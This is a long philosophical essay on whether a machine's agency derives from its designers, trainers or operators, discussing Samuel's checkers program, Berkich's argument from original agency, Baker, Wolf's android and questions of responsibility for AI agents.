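# Whether a machine's agency is inherited from its designers, operators or trainers

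## What would it mean for a machine to inherit agency?

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, rather than merely to be moved or to affect other things. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether machines can have it, and one reason for doubt is where a machine's goals come from. People build machines for their own purposes, so when a chess program attacks a queen or a robot vacuum cleaner heads for a dusty corner, the purpose may belong to the people behind the machine. The machine's agency would then be inherited, much as a signature stamp carries its owner's authority. These people may be designers, who specify the machine, trainers, who set the feedback that shapes it, or operators, who direct it in use, and one person may fill all three roles.

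### Agency and its minimum

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry notes that, in a very broad sense, anything that brings about a change is an agent. In that sense, acid acts on metal. Philosophers usually use the term much more narrowly, for the performance of intentional actions, which the standard theory explains by the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. Pacherie points out that taking human intentional action as the model makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. Work on machines therefore often starts with minimal agency, the least that separates agents from other things, which doesn't require reflection, consciousness or responsibility.

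Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the example of a glacier to argue that agents must be subject to some standard of success. A glacier carves a valley, but it cannot do so correctly or incorrectly. A heart is subject to a standard, since its function is to pump blood and it can do so well or badly, but nobody thinks a heart is an agent. Being subject to a standard is therefore necessary for agency but not sufficient.

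A thermostat, which turns on the heating when it registers that the room is cold, is a harder case. The usual textbook classification of AI systems, summarised in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), counts it as a "simple reflex agent", a device that follows fixed rules linking conditions to actions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes it as a delegated system, below the minimum for agency, because all it does with its setpoint is compare the current temperature against it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that explains some of the disagreement. They suggest that an agent is a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep following the same rule, so it fails the test. But its designers would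 probably have built a different thermostat if they had known of the alteration, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass when taken together. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever creates them, which is one fairly precise sense in which agency can be inherited.

Butlin illustrates the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory with a foraging bird that pecks about, finds red pellets palatable and learns to eat them selectively. A visual state that correlates with red pellets comes to cause the pecking, because it correlated with them while the bird was learning. For Dretske, this makes the eating an action, governed by something like a thought about pellets. No one chose red for the bird, although it inherited the palate that made red pellets worth eating.

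*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for agency, taken largely from earlier work in the philosophy of biology: the system has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. To illustrate the second condition, the paper contrasts a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball with a bird flapping its wings. The wall's fall comes from the ball and its operator, while the flapping seems to come from within the bird. A robot is harder to classify, because its motors drive its wheels from inside but a designer arranged for them to do so. Abel and colleagues hold that such cases have no answer independent of a frame, because the answer depends on which variables an observer includes in the causal model. If they are right, attributing the robot's action to its designer depends on a choice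 of frame as much as attributing it to the robot does.

Some theories of agency also require consciousness. At a symposium reported in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), the ethicist Patricia Gautrin observed that if agency requires subjective experience, even a highly sophisticated machine may lack genuine moral agency. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, argued that the kinds of agency relevant to safety and governance do not require consciousness. The question of inheritance arises on both views. A conscious machine could still have aims that someone else installed, and one could still ask whose purposes explain the behavior of a machine without experience.

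### Original and derived

The vocabulary for this question comes from an older debate about meaning. In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, and it has no special connection with intending. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explain in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, while an iceberg is not about anything. A printed encyclopedia's article on Napoleon is about him only because people who know of him wrote it in a language that other people use to talk about him. Its intentionality is derived, meaning that it depends on users or makers, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes pictures and signposts in the same way. Original intentionality would not depend on users or makers. Thoughts are the usual candidates, though Dennett and Haugeland favour theories on which even thoughts lack it.

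They then imagine loading the encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user might think a person was answering. On the traditional view, nothing important has changed, because the answers still get their meaning from people and the computer's only goal, to answer correctly, is an artificial one that people gave it.

Original agency belongs to the thing itself. A thing has derived agency when it is said to have agency only because it carries out another agent's purposes, as a computer does for people who want answers. One argument against machine agency holds that every robot's agency is derived entirely from its designer.

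Agency and intentionality can nevertheless exist separately. The printed encyclopedia represents a great deal but does not act, and a device might conceivably have states with a meaning of their own and still pursue no goal. Acting without representing also seems possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues on which bacteria are minimal agents, because a bacterium regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that keep it in existence. It needs no mental picture of that goal. The theory denies minimal agency to present machines because they do not maintain themselves by a metabolism, not because they were designed. A proof that a machine's symbols get their meaning from people would therefore not settle whether its actions also get their purpose from people.

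### Four things a machine might inherit

"Inherit" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to existence, aims, control or responsibility. A machine gets its existence from its makers if they caused it to exist with the parts it has. It gets its aims from them if they chose what it works towards. Control concerns who determines what the machine does when it acts, and who could steer or stop it. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the result, by explaining it, taking the blame or paying for the damage.

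Different people can cause an agent to exist, give it its aims, control its acts and be responsible for them, as the case of a child shows. An adopted girl may owe her existence to one couple and her love of the violin to another. Even if her adoptive parents instilled that love deliberately, at sixteen she still decides whether to practise tonight and how to finger a difficult passage, so the source of the aim does not control the act. A stranger who pulls her out of the road controls her movement for a moment, without having made her or taught her anything. Responsibility shifts with age and circumstance. If she throws a ball through a neighbour's window at four, her parents may have to pay, even though the throw was hers. If she does it at thirty, they probably will not, although she is still their daughter.

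This shows only that inferring "they did it" from "they made it" requires a further premise, and machines may still differ from children in ways that supply one. Designers can sometimes write a machine's aims into it, which parents cannot do with a child. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that current AI agents get their goals mostly from the humans operating them, and have latitude in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. In a talk summarised by Facal, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre gives these external goals as a reason to distinguish AI agents from agents in the philosophical sense, which direct themselves towards their own ends. Jeff Sebo, in another of the talks, warns against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, since biology and upbringing also shape people from outside.

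Both of them are talking mainly about aims, which leaves much undecided, as a driverless taxi shows. The manufacturer built the car, and the passenger chose the destination. But when a cyclist swerves in front of it, the car has to brake or turn before it could consult a human, as Chai and Railton stress, so neither the manufacturer nor the passenger is steering at that moment. A court might still make the company that runs the taxi pay for a crash.

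### Four ways of making a machine

How much of a machine's behaviour its makers determine in advance depends partly on how they make it. The most direct way is to program it by writing down the rules it will follow. Butlin mentions a robot programmed to move efficiently through one particular maze. Each turn helps it reach the exit, but the programmer worked out the route and the robot learned nothing. When people program a machine, they supply the goal, the rules and usually the facts on which the rules are based. They don't determine which inputs the program will receive or, where the rules are complicated, what the rules will produce together. A chess programmer may specify how to search through positions and how to score them without knowing which move will score highest.

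In supervised learning, people give a system the right output for each of many inputs, and an algorithm adjusts the system to bring its outputs closer to the right ones. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, AlexNet assigned a probability to every category. The algorithm compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts influence one another, so that the correct category would tend to score higher in future. People supply the examples, the correct answers, the layout of the network and the rule for correcting it. They do not specify the final weights, or which features of a picture the network will come to treat as signs of, for example, a panda. The network's answer to one image does not affect which image it receives next.

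In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a score instead of from right answers. It observes the state of its environment and acts, then receives a number, the reward, and a new state that depends partly on its action. It adjusts its behaviour to increase reward over time, so it can learn to take an action that earns nothing now but makes reward possible later. In 2015 a system called DQN reached human-level play on Atari video games by this method, learning each game separately from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimated the total future reward to expect from each action in a given state. After each action, it moved that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value it estimated for the best action in the new state. Over many games, this raised the estimated value of earlier moves that scored nothing themselves but led to a high score. People supply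 the reward rule, the environment, the available actions and the learning algorithm, but they do not specify the policy, the pattern of behaviour that will earn the reward. Butlin argues that learning of this kind gives a system goals.

People can also evolve a program. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate programs, often random ones, and scores each with a rule called the fitness function. If the programs control a walking robot, the score might be how far the robot walks before it falls over. The algorithm copies the better candidates, varies the copies by making small random changes or splicing two together, scores the new generation, and repeats the cycle many times. The population changes over time, but no single candidate has to learn anything. Butlin draws the same contrast in nature, where selection changes how common traits are in a population, while learning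 preserves or modifies the features of one system. People supply the fitness function, the format of the programs, the means of variation and the test conditions. They don't specify the winning program, and they may find it hard to explain how it works.

Developers of current language models combine several of these methods. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), they typically start with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in huge collections of text. Butlin classes this as very close to supervised learning, with the text itself providing the right answer. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning or an alternative that also uses feedback on responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two possible sources of reward, a second model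 that has learned from people's comparisons of pairs of answers and an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of reinforcement learning that covered software engineering, search, mathematics, office work, safety and more, in which the model made 16 attempts at each sampled task.

Reward has a limited role in this sequence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that reward can strengthen good behaviour only once the model already produces some of it. Much of the behaviour that a trainer rewards in a language model therefore first came from the demonstrations and the pre-training text, and most of the people who wrote that text were not thinking of a machine. Anyone who claims that such a model inherits its aims has to specify whom it inherits them from.

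## What is the argument that machines have only their designers' agency?

In September 1960 Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, answered an article in *Science* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned that learning machines could escape their makers' control. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which Samuel wrote that a machine has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, fixed in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also supplied. Apart from an occasional malfunction, he held, nothing comes out of a machine that somebody didn't put in. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

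Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the saying that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put into it. He observed that people often take this to mean they can interrupt a machine or change its policy whenever they like. He replied that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main example was checkers programs, which after 10 to 20 hours of play could beat the people who wrote them. The programs used tactics that their programmers might not have foreseen, and they adjusted the weight they gave to different features of a position. He also worried about speed. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

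Neither example shows that a machine had purposes of its own. The factory's goal came from its owner, who goes bankrupt because the machine keeps pursuing it. Wiener himself wrote of "the purpose put into the machine" and urged people to make sure it was the one they really wanted. He was arguing mostly about control, and Samuel about aims. Both could be right, since a person can give a machine its aim and then lose control of how the machine pursues it.

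### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel knew learning machines well because he had written a program that learned to play checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of features of the position. Samuel listed features that might matter, but the program learned their weights, including whether each feature counted for or against a player. He refused to add standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play well.

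Samuel made an exception for the number of pieces. He always assumed that the machine gained by reducing its opponent's pieces relative to its own. If he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at giving pieces away. He described the sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. He also had to supply what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, almost every line of play still leads to a win, so a program that scores all wins equally may never finish the game. Samuel lowered a position's score slightly for each further move of look-ahead, which led the program to choose quick wins and slow defeats. Several of his early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked something like this.

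The give-away example supports Samuel's claim about aims. The program worked out how to play, but nothing it learned could have changed what counted as playing well. His claim about subsidiary intentions is weaker. The program might, for example, have come to give great weight to controlling the centre of the board. That preference would serve the aim Samuel chose, but he need not have held it himself, since he didn't know the correct weights. It would come partly from his learning rule and partly from the games the program had played.

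In *God and Golem, Inc.* (preface dated 1963), Wiener granted that in one sense the designer builds in all of a machine's unexpected intelligence. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen every habit his program would acquire, he should have had no difficulty beating it. Instead, the program beat him rather consistently for a considerable period, until he took some instruction and practised. Wiener added that a learning machine absorbs part of its playing style from its opponents. If so, the people who "put in" what comes out include opponents who had no part in writing the program.

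The statistician I. J. Good often heard at symposia that a computer does only what people program it to do, except when it goes wrong. Good (1962) thought this old saying had "begun to wear thin" now that computers played checkers and proved elementary theorems. Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on a paper that Wiener had written in 1952, Samuel (1981) praised Wiener's earlier view that the danger from machines is not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". He wrote that computers had become far more complex since then, but the conclusion was still valid.

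### Berkich's problem of original agency

In *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* (Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi), the philosopher Don Berkich turns a similar thought into an explicit argument, which he calls the problem of original agency. He begins with an android, imagined by the philosopher Susan Wolf, that an operator directs from moment to moment. Berkich says the android's agency is the operator's. He then asks whether a machine that runs unattended on a stored program inherits its programmer's agency in the same way, and offers two cases.

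In one example, a paranoid survivalist called Ted keeps his gun trained on the door of his shack to kill anyone who tries to enter. After twenty hours he nods off. When he wakes, he rigs up strings and pulleys that fire the gun into the doorway whenever the door opens, and goes to bed. Suppose the trap kills the postman. Berkich says that it could do so only because Ted built it as he did, so its agency is wholly derived from Ted's. It would make far more sense to confine Ted in a secure psychiatric hospital than to confine the trap.

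In the other case, Ted is also a brilliant roboticist who builds a robot guard called R2D3, with wheels, two cameras and three arms that end in automatic guns. The cameras turn towards anything that moves and pick out faces by cues such as symmetry. R2D3 compares each face with a database of friends and treats anyone it cannot match as a foe. It also adapts, adding a person to the database whenever Ted opens the door and speaks to them in a normal tone. The regular postman is therefore safe, but when he falls ill and a substitute walks into the yard, R2D3 kills the substitute without malfunctioning. Berkich again concludes that people should disable the robot to prevent further deaths, but that this would not be punishment, and that Ted is still the one who belongs in the hospital.

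Berkich then sets out the general argument in four premises:

1. Necessarily, any agent has original agency.
2. Necessarily, anything designed and programmed has only derived agency.
3. Necessarily, anything that has only derived agency lacks original agency.
4. Every machine must be designed and programmed.

He concludes that no machine can be an agent.

The argument is valid. M stands for being a machine, D for being designed and programmed, V for having only derived agency, O for having original agency and A for being an agent. The premises are M → D, D → V, V → ¬O and A → O. The last is equivalent to ¬O → ¬A, so together they imply M → ¬A. Since every step holds necessarily, the conclusion does too, which is why Berkich can say that machines *cannot* be agents. If he had claimed only that every machine so far has had a designer and a programmer, he could have concluded only that no machine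 so far is an agent.

Two of the premises, that agents have original agency and that having only derived agency rules out original agency, follow almost directly from the meanings of the terms. The premise that machines must be designed and programmed is an ordinary claim about how people make machines, though programs that learn or evolve fit it less well. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that whatever is designed and programmed has *only* derived agency. An employee who carries out her employer's plan serves someone else's purposes but is also an agent in her own right. To exclude machines from agency, Berkich has to show that a designer's purposes prevent the machine from having any of its own.

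### Is R2D3 derivative or just simple?

Berkich argues that the agency of Ted's trap is wholly Ted's because the trap can kill only because Ted built it a certain way. This follows only if a built thing's agency is always wholly its builder's, which is the premise the trap was supposed to support. The verdict on the trap is surely correct, but a simpler explanation is that strings and pulleys are too simple to be agents, wherever they come from. If a storm had wound a fishing line round a door handle and the trigger of a gun, the result would have no designer, but nobody would call it an agent.

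The verdict on R2D3 also depends on a question about responsibility. Suppose Ted had trained a dog to attack strangers, and the dog killed the postman. The police would arrest Ted, and someone might destroy the dog to prevent more deaths, which is also Berkich's reason for scrapping the robot. It would not follow that the dog did nothing, or that it attacked only in the sense that a string pulls a trigger. Most people would also find it absurd to send the dog to a psychiatric hospital. The absurdity of sending R2D3 to one shows that it is not a suitable patient, and probably that it is not to blame, but something can have minimal agency without being a suitable patient or being to blame.

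A better test removes the designer and changes nothing else. Imagine that an accident in a scrapyard assembles an exact duplicate of R2D3, with the same database, and that the duplicate rolls into the street and shoots someone dead. Nobody designed it, so there is no one in Ted's position to blame. Yet the duplicate seems no more of an agent than the original, and for much the same reasons. It matches faces against a list and fires. If someone altered its guns so that each shot opened the gate to intruders, it would keep shooting, so it fails Kenton and colleagues' test, as the thermostat does. It can learn whom Ted speaks to calmly, but it cannot learn from the results of its own shooting. These defects would be enough to deny R2D3 agency even if it had never had a designer.

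If Ted had designed a robot that learned from experience which ways of guarding a house work, changed its methods when they failed, and held its fire when it saw a stranger carrying a mailbag, it would be much less obvious that the robot was only an extension of Ted. Berkich considers a similar case, in which R2D3 spares the substitute postman, and answers that complicated and adaptive design is still design. That is true, but by itself it only repeats that the robot has a designer. A crude robot may seem to be only an extension of its designer because it is crude, and Berkich relies on the premise about design to reach the same verdict about a sophisticated one. The cases therefore illustrate the premise but give little independent reason to believe it.

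This does not refute the premise. Samuel's program suggests one way to defend it, since the program could keep improving its play indefinitely without ever changing the instruction that made pieces worth taking. A defender could argue that a machine has no purposes of its own if someone else fixed its goal and it cannot revise that goal. But this argument depends on the goal being fixed rather than on the machine being designed, so it would apply equally to an animal that could not revise its goals and would not apply to a machine that could.

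### Chains, training and surprises

Berkich anticipates the objection that people do not design and program every machine. Some machines design others, which he says have derived agency at two or more removes. Trainers develop the algorithms of still other machines by reward and punishment, or by the directed evolution of a genetic algorithm. He replies that the agency of these machines is also derivative, and comes from whoever rewards or punishes them or directs their evolution.

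These replies stretch the premise about design a long way. Ted chose every pulley in his trap, but someone who evolves a walking program may never look at the winning code. If the premise covers both, it must be that deliberately guiding how a thing develops leaves it with only derived agency, no matter what the guide leaves undecided. The trap doesn't support that broader claim, because Ted decided everything about it except who would open the door.

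The other objection is that machines surprise their designers. Berkich holds that when R2D3 does something unexpectedly sensible, the credit belongs to its designer and never to the machine. He is right that surprise proves little by itself, since a pair of dice can surprise the person who made them. Surprise depends on what the designer knew, and a more patient designer might have predicted the same behaviour. So Samuel's loss to his own program, which Wiener cites, does not show that the program had purposes of its own.

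Giving the designer all the credit is harder to justify. If R2D3 spared the substitute postman, one could admire Ted's engineering, but it would be odd to praise him for mercy when he wanted every intruder dead. A designer can deserve credit for building a capable machine without deserving credit for what it does with its capabilities, especially when it acts against the designer's wishes. That doesn't mean the robot deserves the praise, and perhaps nobody does.

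Berkich says that if machines can have at most derived agency, discussions of robot ethics are mostly pointless. That seems too strong if robot ethics includes how people should build and use robots, because Ted's choices would still matter if all the agency were his.

### Baker's argument from the first person

An older argument against machine agency does not depend on where a machine's purposes come from. Lynne Rudder Baker, a philosopher of mind, published it in 1981 in "Why Computers Can't Act". *Machine Intentions* (Berkich 2018) reconstructs it as follows: an agent must be able to form intentions, which requires an irreducible first-person perspective, and machines lack such a perspective, so they are not agents.

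Baker took her account of intention from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that intending to do something means being disposed to think "I shall do it" with endorsement. The word "I" matters because no name or description can replace it. In the Greek myth, Oedipus demands that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. His thought is about the right man, but he wouldn't express it with "I". Baker held that someone who could not think of himself as "I" might be conscious of his thoughts but not conscious of them as his own.

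Baker argued that a machine can never acquire a first-person perspective, even through programming, because it can only process information by explicit rules. She held that no amount of third-person information about someone compels the step to "that's me". Oedipus could learn the killer's height, his route and the date of the crime and still not realise that he himself was the killer. It follows, on her account, that computers cannot lie, be malevolent, make promises or even try to avoid mistakes, because all of these require intentions.

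In Berkich's full reconstruction, the claim that machines are designed and programmed appears again, but only to establish that machines work by rules. A computer that came together by accident and ran by the same rules would also fail Baker's requirement. And if engineers somehow built a machine with a first-person perspective, nothing in her argument would imply that its intentions were the engineers'. Her objection concerns a capacity that machines lack, whereas the problem of original agency concerns their history, so answering one may not answer the other.

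Baker later weakened the requirement. In work from 1998 to 2013, as Berkich describes it, she distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one, which infants and many animals share and which is enough for minimal agency. Her example is a dog that wants a bone, remembers where it buried the bone and digs there. The dog reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself. Baker also argued in 2008 that artifacts are not a lesser kind of object merely because someone made them for a purpose, and that technology was blurring the line between artifacts and natural things. She mentioned computer programs that mutate, reproduce and compete, and rats whose movements people direct through implanted electrodes.

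None of this commits Baker to the view that machines are agents. Berkich observes that extending her distinction to artifacts might allow machines minimal agency while keeping the robust perspective for persons. But he notes that a critic could deny machines even the simpler kind of intention if programming is as limited as Baker assumed in 1981.

### Programs without a programmer

Berkich answers the original argument on both intention and programming. On intention, he draws on Donald Davidson, who held that a person acts with an intention when a favourable attitude towards some result, together with a belief that the act will bring it about, causes the act in the right way. The last condition excludes flukes. For example, Smith boards a plane marked "London" to reach London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's attitude and belief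 caused him to board, and he got what he wanted, but only by luck.

This account does not include the thought "I shall". Baker could object that Smith must still believe that *he himself* will reach England by boarding. Berkich replies that one can read this belief in two ways. If it is a thought that Smith would express with "I", it requires self-consciousness. If it is just a belief about the person who is in fact Smith, it requires only that he represent himself somehow, which a machine could do without being conscious. Berkich adds that the stricter account is too demanding even for people, since a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" before climbing might act too late to survive.

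Berkich compares Baker's picture of programming to a wind-up toy car whose route depends on a notched disk, so that whoever cuts the notches decides where the car goes. He then imagines a car with an echo-locator, whose disk notches itself as the car meets obstacles, and a car that adjusts its notches according to whether it is getting closer to a goal. Machines with sensors and learning algorithms work more like these, and can use information that no programmer supplied. Genetic algorithms can even produce a program that performs a task when nobody knows how it does so. "Strictly speaking, there is no programmer for such programs," Berkich writes, and he says nearly the same about code that other programs write.

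This is in tension with Berkich's argument from original agency. They are partly compatible, since a program might have no programmer and still owe its agency to the person who directed its evolution. But if some programs strictly have no programmer, it is false that every machine must be designed and programmed, unless "programmed" is meant loosely. In the loose sense, the premise about design becomes the broad claim that any deliberate guidance leaves a machine with only derived agency, while in the strict sense the argument does not cover evolved programs. Berkich cannot use the strict sense to make the premise plausible and the loose sense to apply it to every machine.

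Berkich's 2018 paper argues that machines can get information from sources other than their programming. This bears more directly on their beliefs than on their aims, and the paper does not claim that machines have escaped their designers' purposes. His example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, and they mapped the ground and chose routes by comparing obstacles and slopes. Berkich calls this the crudest sort of intention-formation, and says that showing a computer can have beliefs and desires at all would take further argument. Even if the rovers did form intentions, their destinations came from Earth, and Samuel could have classed their choices of route as subsidiary intentions.

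## Does it matter whether people steer, program or instruct a machine?

People can direct a machine by choosing its destination, as mission control did for the Mars rovers. They can also steer it at every moment, program it once and leave it to run, or give it a task in ordinary language and let it work out how to do it. If machines inherit their agency, they probably don't inherit the same thing in each case.

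### Wolf's perfect android

Susan Wolf introduced her android in a discussion of free will. She distinguished the reactive attitudes people take towards one another, such as gratitude and resentment, from the objective attitude a mechanic takes towards a car. A car that won't start may annoy its owner, but punishing the car would be absurd. Wolf asked whether it would be rational to keep resenting and thanking people after learning that physical or psychological causes determine everything they do.

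Berkich's Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi text quotes Wolf's description of an android that looks and behaves exactly like a human being. A programmer stays attached to it and programs its responses day by day or even moment by moment, so nothing it does or thinks surprises him. Wolf compares the pair to an author and a character, or to a magician who completely controls another person's thoughts and movements. The android may choose what it does, but only because the programmer makes it choose that way. She concludes that it is just a vehicle for the programmer's plans, and that only the objective attitude fits the facts.

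Berkich thinks she is wrong about the attitude. For the android to pass as human, the programmer would need constant access to what it sees and hears, and would have to keep sending it instructions. That makes him an operator and the android a remotely operated vehicle, like the ones people use on the ocean floor. It is then reasonable to resent the android, because that is just a way of resenting the operator. Berkich also imagines the operator as a brain in a vat that sees through the android's cameras and can act only through the android. If that brain committed a murder, it would make no sense to lock up the vat and leave the android at large.

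The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Someone who shouts into a telephone is angry with the caller, and both philosophers could describe anger at the android in the same way, since neither thinks there is anyone to resent except the operator. The comparison with a remotely operated vehicle does omit that Wolf's programmer supplies thoughts and choices as well as movements. If the android really had those thoughts, it would be more like the magician's victim than like a submersible. A plain submersible, though, is about as clear a case of inherited agency as there could be, because every purposeful movement it makes is one the operator is making at that moment, and it makes none when the operator is away.

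### After the programmer leaves

Berkich next supposes that the android runs on a stored program with no operator. Wolf assumed that no one could tell her android from a person by its behaviour. He says this assumption begs the question when there is no operator, because whatever makes people think they are responsible would be equally true of the android. If people could tell the difference, he would find the objective attitude plausible. So he judges the unattended android by what it can do. This is hard to reconcile with his own problem of original agency, which denies agency to any machine that has a programmer, however well it behaves.

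The philosopher David Lewis discussed a much simpler unattended machine in *Convention* (1969), a book about how people coordinate their actions. Callahan quotes the passage in *David Lewis and AI*. A railway signalman follows a contingency plan, showing one signal if the track ahead is occupied and another if it is clear. When the railway installs automatic semaphores, the machinery carries out the plan instead, and Lewis calls the person who acted to install it "the original agent". If the railway automated the trains too, only one coordination problem would remain, between the person who chose the plan for the signals and the person who chose the plan for the trains.

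Lewis was counting the parties to a coordination problem, and a semaphore isn't one of them because it doesn't want anything or expect anything of the drivers. Callahan applies Lewis's remark to machines in general. He says that a match between the chess programs Junior and Shredder is really a match between their designers, each trying to build a better contingency plan, and that this remains true however complicated the machinery is. A reader objected that nobody would call a match between Kasparov and Karpov a match between their coaches. Callahan answered that coaches only teach, whereas programmers construct the machine, and that the two champions decided for themselves to play chess.

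However, a machine's complexity does affect how much its designer has decided. Whoever installed a semaphore with one track sensor decided what it would do in both possible situations. With 50 on-off sensors there would be 2^50 situations, about a million billion. The installer could still decide what the semaphore would do in all of them with one rule, such as showing "stop" if any sensor is on, so the number of situations doesn't by itself determine how much the designer has decided. But Shredder's designers, like other chess programmers, decided how the program would select a move without deciding which move it would select.

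Even in the simplest case, once the person stops steering, the machine responds to information that the person doesn't have. A signal may turn red because of a train that its installer never heard of, perhaps decades after his death. His work helps to explain why the next train stops, but it would be strange to say that a dead engineer is stopping it. His control has ended, although the signal still serves the aim he gave it. This doesn't make the signal an agent, any more than Ted's trap became one when Ted went to bed. But if the signal isn't an agent, the reason can't be that someone else is performing its actions at the time.

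### Working on someone else's task

An operator may use a language-model agent without directing its movements or giving it a contingency plan. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes such an agent as a model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the means to run code. The agent takes a step, observes the result and uses it to choose the next step. Loris Degioanni, chief technology officer of the security company Sysdig, agrees with Chai and Railton that people set the goals and agents work out how to reach them. He adds that much of what looks like autonomy is the agent filling gaps in an instruction that seemed clear to the person who wrote it.

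Suppose an operator asks a system for last year's rainfall in Perth. The system had no aim concerning Perth before the request, and it would have looked up Oslo just as readily, with the same weights. Once it delivers the figure, the aim is gone. One could argue from this that the aim was only ever the operator's. A commenter on Callahan's post adds that someone who builds a road for an employer is still an agent because he can quit, which a bulldozer can't do.

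A person can act on aims that someone else chose. A temporary office worker might look up rainfall on Monday and check invoices on Tuesday, care about neither task, and forget both by Wednesday. Her employer chose her aims, but she is the one who searches, misreads a table and starts again. Her agency does not depend on being able to quit, either. A conscript who cannot leave the army and hates his orders still acts when he digs a trench. The ability to quit affects whether he is free, and perhaps whether he is to blame. Language models also decline some requests, so some of them might pass if refusal were the test of agency. A defender of inherited agency would presumably reply that their trainers taught them to refuse.

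A better reply is that the conscript and the office worker have aims of their own for doing what they are told. The conscript wants at least to avoid punishment, and the office worker wants her wages. The rainfall system may have no further aim for which it looks up rainfall. This difference is real, but it depends on what makes the system follow instructions, not on the operator's instruction. For a language model, that is largely a matter of training.

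On some accounts, it doesn't matter where an aim came from. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) assumes functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On the version Köhler uses, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to intervene when the two don't match. He thinks AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go, probably qualifies. It represents the position, has winning as its goal, and tends to make moves that lead to a win. By the same standard, the rainfall system has the aim of finding the figure, even though the operator assigned that aim. Köhler stresses that these conditions are easy to satisfy, which a critic could take as an objection, since a thermostat arguably satisfies them too.

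Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers take a position between these two in *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (2008). They compare computer systems to lawyers, accountants and others who act on a client's behalf. An accountant tries to reduce her client's tax bill, though she gains nothing from the reduction. Computers also serve someone else's interests, but they have no interests or point of view of their own to set aside. The comparison explains how someone can pursue another person's aim and still act, but it is disputed whether this extends to a system that has no aims of its own.

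### Does blame cancel agency?

Berkich supported his verdict on R2D3 by observing that Ted, not the robot, belongs in the hospital. Many people reason similarly about real machines, inferring that a machine did not act if its maker or operator is responsible for what happened.

Employment law provides a counterexample. In common-law countries, an employer must usually compensate people whom an employee wrongs in the course of the work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival's bus. An English court held the company liable even though it had forbidden its drivers to do this. The company had to pay because its driver had acted wrongly, so its liability depended on his agency. This doesn't show that machines are like bus drivers. If a parked lorry rolls downhill because someone forgot the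 brake, its owner may also have to pay, though the lorry hasn't acted. Since a person can be answerable in both cases, a person's liability for harm a machine causes doesn't show whether the machine acted.

Other philosophers argue in the opposite direction, from the machine's agency to the absence of human responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) summarises Andreas Matthias's 2004 claim that there is a growing "responsibility gap". He argued that as computers become more complex and people have less direct control over them, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for what the computers do. Köhler spells out the reasoning behind such claims. The machine can't be responsible, because it lacks the capacities that responsibility requires. But it acts independently enough to interfere with people's control over the outcome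 or their ability to foresee it, and since people need both to be responsible, nobody is responsible.

Both arguments assume that a machine's agency and a human's responsibility for its acts exclude each other. On that assumption, Ted's guilt implies that his robot did nothing, and the robot's independence implies that nobody is guilty.

Köhler rejects that premise. He begins with Sven Nyholm's proposal that current AI has supervised agency, meaning it pursues goals within certain rules while someone with authority over it can stop it or take over. Nyholm compares a self-driving car and its supervising passenger to a child and an adult who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible. Nyholm concludes that people and such machines act together, so theories of joint responsibility apply.

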